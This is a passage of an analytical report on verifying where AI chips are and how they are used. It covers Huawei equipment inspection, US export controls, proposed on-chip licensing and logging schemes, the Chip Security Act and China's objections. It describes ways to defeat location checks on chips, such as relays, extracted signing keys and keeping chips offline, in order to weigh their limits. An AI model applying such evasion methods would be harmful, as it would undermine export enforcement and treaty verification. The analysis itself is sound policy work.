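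In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make the restrictions compulsory. Its draft revision of the Cybersecurity Act would let the EU designate high-risk suppliers and would give mobile operators three years to remove those suppliers' key components. The draft named no company or country and needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. It kept certification for products but added a separate procedure for suppliers from countries that raise security concerns, so a product could pass its technical tests and still be unacceptable.

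### Whether inspection can survive distrust of the supplier

Inspection may not last once a government defines the supplier, rather than the device, as the threat. Australia's guidance and the direction of European policy support this view. If the concern is that Beijing could give Huawei orders, no finding about a base station can resolve it.

Britain is a strong counterexample. The NCSC had assumed since 2003 that the Chinese state might compel Huawei to insert a back door, although it had seen no specific evidence of this in Britain. It created the centre because it distrusted Huawei, and that distrust remained a reason to inspect for nearly ten years. Inspections continued after the ban because operators still had older Huawei equipment to maintain. Distrust ends inspection only when a government treats the supplier's nationality or obligations as disqualifying, and Britain's experts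 had treated them as a risk to manage.

Critics of the British approach can reply that inspection could never have settled the main risk, which is future software updates. Telecoms equipment receives new software throughout its life, so a clean result today doesn't guarantee that the next version is safe. A hostile government would probably wait for a crisis before ordering a company to send a harmful update. If inspectors check each product every two years, the latest inspection is on average a year old. When a supplier issues an urgent fix, the operator has to choose between leaving a known vulnerability open and installing software that nobody has checked.

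Huawei's practices made this problem worse. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of its 5G base station software, and the patches were extremely large, so the centre had to repeat much of its work for each operator. The board wrote that a single good build would provide "no confidence" in a product's long-term security.

Better engineering would have helped inspectors check updates before installation. With small patches and routine binary equivalence, they could review the changed lines, confirm that the new binary was built from the revised source code, and approve the update. The NCSC wanted Huawei to work in roughly this way, and by the end of 2020 Huawei had committed to binary equivalence. But a skilled programmer can hide a flaw in a few lines, and inspection cannot stop a supplier from doing harm by withholding updates.

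The critics are therefore mostly right about mobile networks, which cannot run safely for years without their supplier's help. Their argument is weaker for a device that does one simple job and rarely needs new software, especially if both parties must approve any change. An AI chip is more like a base station, because its maker regularly updates the software that controls it. A separate measuring device attached to the chip could be much simpler, so inspectors would have far less to check after each change.

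## Proposals from 2022 to early 2025 to build controls into AI chips

The Huawei dispute was about imported equipment, but with AI chips the United States worried about exports, because American companies designed the best chips and nobody could reliably tell who was using them a year after the sale. In October 2022, the government stopped most sales of advanced chips to China. Over the next two years, researchers proposed chips that would report on their use or refuse to run without permission, partly as a substitute for that ban. Most of these designs could also help verify an agreement between governments.

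### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued controls requiring sellers to get a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, parts for supercomputers or the machines that make advanced chips. BIS would refuse most applications. The controls also applied to foreign manufacturers because they used American technology. According to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a legal commentary, every high-end chip in the world had some American connection. Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2022), considered the bans much tougher than anything Donald Trump had imposed.

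The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) has the main parts of a securitizing move. In it, officials warned that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The referent object was American national security, with human rights as a supporting concern. Citing an "urgent need", officials also skipped the usual public comment period for the controls on chipmaking machines, although they invited comments afterwards.

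A 2018 law already gave BIS the authority, so Congress did not have to vote. The most important audience was probably the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. Both introduced their own controls in 2023. BIS could now block ordinary commercial sales to a whole country, even when the seller knew of no military use. It justified this by arguing that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, which makes it hard to tell where a product will end up. The ban was therefore broad partly because it was hard to verify how products would be used.

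Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had given a different reason for restricting technology. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) listed computing among three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but Sullivan now said "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). If a Chinese company could prove that its chips did only civilian work, that would address the concern about weapons, but the company would still be reducing the American lead.

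In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also announced that it would put a buyer on its Unverified List if a foreign government held up an American check on that buyer for 60 days. After a further 60-day process, BIS could add the buyer to the Entity List, which already included Huawei. Chinese officials therefore encountered inspection in this dispute as an American demand backed by sanctions, with no right to inspect anything in return.

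A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "sci-tech hegemony", according to AP's *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips*. A week later she objected to America's "overstretching of the national security concept", according to Xinhua's *China to work with intl community to oppose protectionism, bullying practices* (2022). Both statements treat the controls as a disguised commercial measure. In December, China filed a complaint with the World Trade Organization.

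### Shavit's logs of training runs

In March 2023, the Harvard researcher Shavit proposed a way to find out what a data centre's chips had been doing. The paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit 2023), is named after a DeepMind language model. A model in training consists of numbers called weights, which change at every step, and each chip holds some of them. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, copies that chip's weights at random moments. The owner keeps the copy, and the chip records only its hash, a short fingerprint.

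The owner also keeps a full record of every training run, including the data, the settings and earlier versions of the model. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the owner must produce the record of the run it came from. The two sides load the record onto isolated computers that both trust, repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the weights come out nearly the same. The inspectors learn whether the run broke a rule but never see the data or the model.

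Inspectors need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips spends a year on a forbidden run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. At full speed the run occupies about 4,030 chips, or 4.03% of the stock. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, the chance that it has saved at least one in a month is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. One inspected chip therefore exposes the run with a probability of about 0.0403 × 0.95, or 3.8%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the number of inspections n must satisfy

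(1 − 0.038)^n = 0.1

which gives about 60 inspections over the year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would require about 24,300, so the scheme suits only very large runs. To catch runs of about 10^25 operations among ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

The chipmaker signs the firmware, and the chip refuses to run any other version. The owner must therefore trust that the firmware doesn't record more than the chipmaker admits. The inspectors worry instead that the chipmaker has helped the owner by writing firmware that can stop logging. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the chip's security component so that the owner and inspectors can look for back doors. Inspectors would also examine chips for physical damage, which partly addresses Blaze's point that Clipper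 relied on a chip in a suspect's hands.

Nobody had yet developed the secure method that the scheme needed for checking the training records, and researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the test. The firmware also could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Owners would therefore have to keep some chips outside the system, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that owners let them monitor.

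### Operating licences and limits on connecting chips

On 8 January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The paper described a security module that would stop a chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. It combined this with verification inside a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of the processor. The chip's owner could make a claim about a training run, such as how much computing it used, and the sealed part would produce evidence for the claim without revealing the code or data. An outsider would have to trust the manufacturer's keys and the strength of the seal, and existing chips could not guarantee that the seal would withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

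Ten days later Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a working paper on related mechanisms, including one called offline licensing. Petrie (2024) turned the idea into a detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. A licence is a small file that contains a chip's identity number, a licence number, an allowance of clock cycles and a regulator's digital signature. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, the identity number matches its own and the licence number is higher than any it has used. It then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until the owner loads another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little over six days on a chip running at 1.8 billion cycles a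 second.

This mechanism would make a poor spying tool because the chip transmits nothing. It can sit in a building with no outside connection, and the owner can request licences by emailing a list of chip numbers. A regulator might also ask where the chips are and what they are for, but would have to trust the answer or check it some other way. But the owner does give up control. Petrie points out that regulators could halt the use of chips by not issuing new licences.

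CNAS's later working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), rejected an "at-will remote shutdown capability". But with six-day licences, a regulator could still shut a chip down within a week by declining to renew. A year's supply of licences would protect the owner much better, yet Petrie lists stockpiling among the attacks that the design should prevent. Preventing it makes sense if the owner is a smuggler, but a stockpile would be a reasonable safeguard for a government that has signed an agreement and fears the other side's bad faith.

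Splitting the regulator's key solves only part of the problem. Petrie suggests that each licence might need signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators, and CNAS's December paper also mentions licences that need several parties' agreement. But a chip recognises those regulators only because their public keys are in its firmware, and the manufacturer could sign new firmware containing different keys. An owner could refuse to install it, but CNAS wanted the security module to force updates so that owners could not keep using firmware with known flaws. A Chinese owner would therefore still have to trust an American company and the government that can give it orders.

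RAND's other idea, the "fixed set", would prevent large clusters without restricting individual chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly. An H100 can exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 64 for a high-end gaming card. Under a fixed set, a chip would communicate at full speed with only a limited group of others, so its owner could run many smaller jobs but not train a leading model. The chip would report nothing to anyone. In CNAS's version, the exporter could change the limit as technology improves, so the owner would have to trust the exporter not to tighten it in a dispute. Manufacturers could instead make the limit permanent, but then it would soon be out of date.

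### Rules that several governments could program

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposed a design centred on joint control. A secure processor beside the AI chip would check each program before the chip could run it, using rules that governments had adopted together. The rules could limit the size of a training run, require safety tests during it, or make a finished model unusable on chips without such a processor. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from different parties.

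The memo argues that governments could do without chip registries, location tracking and even human inspectors, because each chip would enforce the rules itself. The device would then have to be almost impossible to defeat. The memo suggests a sealed case and a charge of nanothermite, which would burn hot enough to destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the device. In one version, the charge would also go off if the device's own power supply failed.

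An owner would have to trust the other governments not to adopt hostile rules and the sensors not to misfire. It would also have to trust whoever assembled the device. The memo leaves that problem out of scope, including the risk of tampering with components in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA staff adding implants to network equipment while it was being shipped.

### Two purposes and their order

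Most of these texts offered the same mechanism for enforcing American export controls and for verifying agreements, but they differed over which came first.

| Text | Export controls | Agreements between governments |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit, March 2023 | Chipmakers might be able to resume lost sales | A main purpose, along with domestic regulation |
| CNAS, January 2024 | An "especially promising near-term application" | Among the "later applications" |
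| Petrie, April 2024 | The main purpose, possible within about a year | Hardly discussed |
| *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, August 2024 | Joint rules could be more precise than export controls alone | The main purpose |
| CNAS, December 2024 | First in a list of uses, as a way to catch smugglers | Third in the list, alongside domestic reporting rules |

Shavit treated the October 2022 ban as an example of what happens when governments cannot distinguish harmful computing from harmless computing. If the United States and China could agree on permitted uses and verify them, the United States might lift some restrictions. The paper calls the system "fundamentally non-coercive" because the inspected party has to keep consenting. It also suggests that inspectors use their "leverage" to get owners to submit more chips, which is in some tension with that description.

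The Washington papers had a more immediate audience in BIS. When it tightened its controls in October 2023, BIS asked for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and said it might exempt such chips from the ban. The full title of RAND's paper refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" in two export-control categories. CNAS wanted the government to promise chip companies better access to foreign markets if they built the features, which would fund the research without public money. Its January report recommended talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, whose cooperation would help put the mechanisms in all leading chips. The papers discussed China mainly as a destination for chips that needed controlling.

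The emphasis on exports continued into 2025. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed supplementing export controls with firmware that would disable a chip in an unauthorised area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) had a broader aim, but its first example of licensing was still a chip that thieves or smugglers might divert. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, the American congressman Foster (2025) supported location circuits and expiring licences to counter smuggling, as well as international cooperation on licensing chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the Senate the same month, also addressed smuggling.

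### Vipra's objection

In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* (2024), Jai Vipra, a researcher at the FGV law school in Rio de Janeiro, argued against building any such controls. Vipra pointed out that the United States could make them a condition of export everywhere, because all the most advanced chips depend on American technology at some stage. The US government would then decide what computing the rest of the world could do. Vipra also expected function creep, in which officials use a tool beyond its original purpose, as when police acquire facial recognition to find missing children and then use it for mass surveillance.

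CNAS had written that the mechanisms could make new agreements possible by providing a "trustworthy verification platform". Vipra replied that nobody could verify the United States, which might make unmonitored chips for its own use or keep hidden access to other countries' chips. On this view, trust has to come before an agreement, and American pressure would also encourage other countries to develop separate chip industries, so the controls would cover fewer chips.

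Vipra's claim about trust is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles in 1972 without trusting each other, because each could check compliance with its own satellites. But this precedent supports a narrower version of the objection, since China would be relying on American firmware rather than its own instruments. An agreement would also have to deal with unmonitored American chips. Shavit's scheme includes international monitoring of chip factories for this reason, whereas a licence on exported chips does not cover the exporter's own chips. The prediction about separate industries is harder to assess, because an outright ban gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips than a licensed sale would.

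Proponents answered fears of surveillance by saying that verification does not require secret access. In CNAS's January report, the owner makes a claim and the chip supports it, with no hidden monitoring or back door. The December paper cites Clipper as an example of what to avoid. This is a good answer to fears of spying, but Vipra's objection to the controls would apply even if engineers could protect privacy and data completely. Foreign buyers had also objected to Clipper although its access was no secret, and an operating licence likewise leaves a key with a foreign regulator.

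### Would China have distrusted these chips anyway?

China would probably have distrusted any American control built into AI chips, even if the researchers proposing it had never mentioned exports, because it would still have reported on Chinese computers or been able to stop them. By 2022, China had restricted foreign encryption for more than two decades, and even Germany, a US ally, had objected to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

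Yet China's distrust had limits, and in 2015 it voted for TPM 2.0, a standard that left room for Chinese chips and ciphers. It had more reason to consider a design like that than one that kept the keys in American hands. Most of the export-control proposals kept the keys there because they were designed for an owner who had promised nothing and might be a smuggler. For the same reason, Petrie tried to prevent stockpiling, and CNAS let the exporter adjust the limit on connected chips.

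The connection with export controls also meant that Chinese officials could object to American chips without evidence of a hidden function, which they would have needed to accuse a chip of spying. They could cite published proposals to argue that Americans wanted the power to switch off chips in China, as Chinese critics later did. Engineers can check a chip for a transmitter, but they cannot show that a foreign regulator will renew a licence next year. Sullivan's speech made it harder to reassure China by suggesting that Washington might still want to hold the country back even if every check found nothing wrong.

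The export controls probably did not create the suspicion, but they made it more justified and harder to answer. It is less clear that the researchers could have avoided this, because BIS was offering exemptions, chip companies wanted their sales back, and a treaty device had no comparable customer in 2024. The researchers could still have given more attention to who would sign the firmware, which was a problem for both export controls and treaty verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025, proposed moving much of the checking to separate, narrow-purpose hardware and a data centre that both sides would verify, so that less would depend on the exported chip.

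## The Chip Security Act from May 2025 to December 2026

The Chip Security Act was the first of these ideas to come close to becoming American law, and it was modest. Members of both parties introduced it in Congress in May 2025, after reports that smugglers were taking Nvidia's best AI chips to China. It would make the Commerce Department require some form of location verification for advanced chips sold abroad. It would not limit what anyone computes with them, and treaties hardly came up in the debate. Yet by August Nvidia was warning of back doors, and Chinese regulators had cited the American tracking proposals when they summoned the company, as Fortune (2025) reported.

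### Timing a chip's reply

One way to locate a chip, called ping-based location verification, is to time its response to a signal. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server uses the matching public key to check that the right chip responded. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old response. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

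Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way, so

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.001 s = 200 km

The chip is probably closer than that, because cables take detours, routers delay data and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can also add delay deliberately. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, but nobody can make it look nearer, because its signal would have to exceed the speed limit. (Radio travels through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious inspector would allow for 300 km.) A fast reply therefore rules out a distant location, but a slow reply is inconclusive.

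Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server by fibre, and about 17 by radio. A reply in 2 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That accuracy requires a round trip of about a third of a millisecond by fibre, so the server has to be close to the chip.

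A smuggler could put a relay next to the Singapore server and have it forward each signal to a chip in Shenzhen. The extra distance would normally delay the reply enough to expose the relay. But internet traffic often takes indirect routes, and a server that allowed for this by accepting replies within 30 milliseconds would also accept one from Shenzhen over a direct line.

A more serious attack is to extract the chip's private key and load it into a cheap computer near the server. That computer can then answer the server while the chip runs in China, and the server would receive a valid signature after a short delay. The thief would have to extract each chip's key separately, unless one flaw exposed many keys or the manufacturer had kept copies that leaked.

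A smuggler can also keep the chip offline, in which case the server gets no reply and officials learn that the chip is missing but not where it went. And a chip can pass every test while a Chinese company rents it over the internet, a practice the Commerce Department tried to restrict with separate rules in November 2026.

### How many chips were missing

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But by 3 December 2026 he had told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

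The size of the smuggling trade is uncertain. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips for 2024 and 2025 together. CSET, where Feldgoise is a researcher, published an assessment of chip tracking in October 2026.

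The two figures are roughly compatible. At an assumed $30,000 each, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, and that rate over two years would give about 270,000. But both figures depend on guesses about what investigators have missed. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. If half the trade is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known amount.

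Even the lower figures matter for an agreement on AI development. A training run of 10^26 operations over 100 days needs about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 450,000 chips of that speed could do about 15 such runs at once, and sales records would list all of those chips in the wrong country.

CSET's researchers judged five kinds of location check by whether outsiders could verify the result and whether the method was accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals qualified. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and satellite positioning were not secure enough. In simulations of more than ten million combinations of conditions, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise nevertheless said timed signals had serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for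 following up suspicious results.

The researchers expected location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but said nobody could know how much smuggling the checks would deter. Leads and higher smuggling costs may be enough for export enforcement, where catching one large ring is a success, but a treaty partner would want to know how many chips were still missing.

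### How the bill changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. The comparison below draws on two sources. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) is a blog post that quotes the committee's text. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (House Rules Committee, July 2025) shows some of the original wording next to its replacement.

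| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| What counts as a check | Chips "outfitted with" mechanisms for location verification | Chips "secured by" a mechanism, which can be a periodic audit |
| Rules on reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
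| Stronger mechanisms, if suitable | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them, within two more years |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and the stronger ones as late as December 2030.

The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" matters because an audit can secure a chip without anyone altering it. Under the March version, Commerce would choose among methods that include audits, timed signals and companies' attestations. These attestations are companies' own statements about their chips, which are much weaker evidence than the signed statement a chip can produce. The text calls for "reliable verification" only "to the maximum extent practicable", but that would still give Commerce grounds to reject a bare declaration.

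Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can bring chips that were lent out back to the building in time for the count. The 1987 missile treaty avoided this problem with short-notice inspections.

The longer deadline and the words "secured by" already appear in the draft of 15 July 2025, about two weeks before Beijing summoned Nvidia, so Congress started to soften the bill before China complained. Rehman assumes the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, was mainly responsible, which fits the timing but is still a guess.

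The bill's basic requirement is a mechanism to detect diversion, which does not involve a kill switch. Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat and former physicist who cosponsored it, originally wanted one, and told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned rules both for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. In November 2026 he still planned to require operating licences, but in a separate, stricter bill the following year. Buyers could reasonably worry that a location check would lead to a licence requirement, although the hardware requirements differ, since a chip can report its location without obeying any outside command.

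Another version appeared in June 2026 as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the text from the House Rules Committee (2026), Commerce "may" include the reporting rule that it previously had to issue. The amendment also required the department to explain how the rules could work in countries with privacy laws or laws that require certain data to stay in the country, and to be flexible where those laws made it necessary.

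### A "gift to hackers" or a customs check

Nvidia published its main attack on tracking in August 2025, in English and Chinese, a few days after the Chinese summons. According to 3DTested, Nvidia urged American policymakers to drop proposals to track or disable chips through hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes the company as saying "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip.

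The Clipper comparison fits kill switches well, since anyone who steals an official's credentials could also send the shutdown command. It is a poor fit for location checks that time signals, because Clipper relied on secret keys that could decrypt calls, while a location server needs only public keys, which give a thief no access to the chip or its data. The requirement would also be published, whereas the term "back door" usually implies secrecy.

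A location check still carries some risks, though they don't make it a back door. Software that answers outside signals gives attackers one more program to probe, and someone could steal the list of locations. These are good reasons to keep the software small and the list secure.

Nvidia benefited from treating the features as one danger. The argument gave Congress a reason not to require them, and it reassured Chinese regulators, who had just questioned the company about the H20, a chip that the American government had only recently let it sell in China. The SIA argued less dramatically in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", which implied that Congress should wait. This argument gained its members time even when it didn't stop the bill.

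Supporters answered that the technology was ordinary. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed to prototypes on H100 chips and noted that chips already send their makers extensive data on temperature and power use. It also quoted Nvidia calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations wanted the method validated at global scale before Congress required it, but the Fund objected that nobody could validate it at that scale without first deploying it.

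But the supporters' reassurance that chips already send so much data home may make foreign buyers more worried, since changes in power use can reveal when a data centre is busy.

Supporters also described the device in two ways. FDD Action called it a way to close an "enforcement gap", which makes it sound like a customs check. In another appeal, FDD Action said China stole chips because it was behind in an "AI arms race", and quoted a former official's forecast that by 2027 the best American chips would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. Arms-race language helps attract votes in Congress, but it also gives Chinese readers reason to think the device is meant to preserve an American lead, as Jake Sullivan's 2022 speech had already suggested.

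Outside engineers took less absolute positions than either side. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the tracking technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. CSET's researchers judged it usable but limited. Neither judgement supports the SIA's suggestion that the requirement might be impossible, although another SIA member could still find it difficult to copy a system that works on one company's newest chips.

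Separately, Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. OODA Loop's *Nvidia* quotes the company's reply: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." Both could be true, because officials can intercept a shipment and add a device without the manufacturer's help, as the NSA did with network equipment. A published design is therefore less reassuring to a buyer, since the server that arrives may contain something the design didn't include.

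Even allies that trust Washington may not want a foreign company or ministry to hold live records of their data centres. The June 2026 clause on data laws suggests that Congress took this concern seriously. A timed signal could be fairly easy to adapt, because a server inside the country could do the measuring and send abroad only a yes or no for each chip, much as a warhead detector shows only a green or red light. The Americans would then have to trust that server, and an ally might be more willing than a rival to share it with them.

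### What Nvidia told Foster, and what it did next

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. The company said little about whether the software could stop smuggling.

Foster went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the bill's measures, and he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. As a cosponsor, Foster has a reason to recall the conversation this way, but his account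 is consistent with Nvidia's earlier statement about feasibility and the product it was already offering.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free software already monitored more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) explains that it estimates location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia gave no start date. The software may work best as an alarm, because a smuggler is unlikely to install it but a registered customer would face questions if its chips stopped reporting.

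The physics of the method had not changed since August 2025, but Nvidia's circumstances had. In November, the company's board reportedly forced Huang out over an affair with a technology executive. American officials suspect the executive of spying for China, and the executive's former employer, Megaspeed of Singapore, is under investigation for smuggling chips. The board reinstated Huang 11 days later, and Congress called him to testify. Nvidia also had less to lose in China. By December it had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there and told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, although less advanced chips had earned it $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter.

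This suggests that commercial interest explains much of Nvidia's earlier resistance to tracking. Its position on kill switches may still be sincere, because Fleet Intelligence is software that customers run and does not need a shutdown command. But in August 2025 the company presented hardware tracking and disabling together as a danger to security. Its software now does much of the tracking, and only customers outside the United States must use it.

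Some of them may accept it for business reasons. Commerce's November rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he told Martin that if promising to install the software helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

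### The defence bill of December 2026

Supporters tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House Rules Committee (2025) received a version in August 2025, but Congress did not enact it that year. In July 2026, senators moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the 2027 bill, and Beijing promptly denounced the plan (Chow, 2026). Of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

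The Huang affair gave the bills new momentum. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). On the same day, 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to go into the package.

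As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill but had not released the final text. The deadlines and permitted methods could still differ from those in the March version, and both houses and President Trump still had to approve the bill.

Scott then opened a televised hearing with Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying that "the only indispensable matter is the sovereignty and security of this country". Scott was appealing to American sovereignty to demand tighter control of chips abroad, whereas governments that object to tracking usually appeal to their own. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said more plainly that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

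This language and the scandal both had limited effects. The House committee had voted unanimously eight months earlier, and the Senate plan dated from July. Supporters had called smuggling a national security threat since the bill was introduced, yet companies still won longer deadlines and a wider choice of methods. The scandal may have persuaded Scott, who as a committee chairman was part of the small enabling audience whose consent mattered, but most of the others had already agreed.

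The act would build some of what a verification agreement needs, including procedures for reporting missing chips and perhaps servers that check chips' locations by timing their replies. Rehman points out that the March version also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and wants Congress to make the record compulsory because it could help verify a treaty later. Such a record would help find undeclared stocks. But it would cover only exported chips and would belong to the American government, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for an equivalent record of chips in the United States.

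## China's response since July 2025

A Chinese regulator cited American plans to track chips as a reason to question Nvidia when the Chip Security Act was less than three months old and no committee had voted on it. Over the next 16 months, officials in Beijing discouraged companies from buying one Nvidia chip, stopped a much better one at the border, and then let in tens of thousands of the better chips while hundreds of thousands more waited in Hong Kong. Officials changed course several times while the hardware stayed much the same, which helps to distinguish fear of a back door from other reasons for refusing the chips.

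### The security ministry's warning and the summons

On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a WeChat article called "Beware of Invisible Espionage Channels Around You". According to Chinascope's *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'*, the ministry warned that makers of foreign chips and devices might have built in back doors that let them switch on a camera or microphone remotely. It also warned that intruders could exploit remote maintenance functions and software updates, which are not back doors in the usual sense. It urged organisations with classified information to use "autonomous and controllable" Chinese chips and operating systems.

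Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration had blocked it anyway in April 2025, then allowed it again in mid-July. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the announcement, in which the CAC claimed that Nvidia's chips had serious security issues, that American lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The CAC told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

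Besides a stalled bill, the regulator could point to the White House's AI Action Plan, published a week earlier, which recommended using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", as Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The denial answers the charge about shutdown better than the one about tracking, because a server can locate a chip by timing its replies, without accessing or controlling it.

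### Who spoke, and who had to listen

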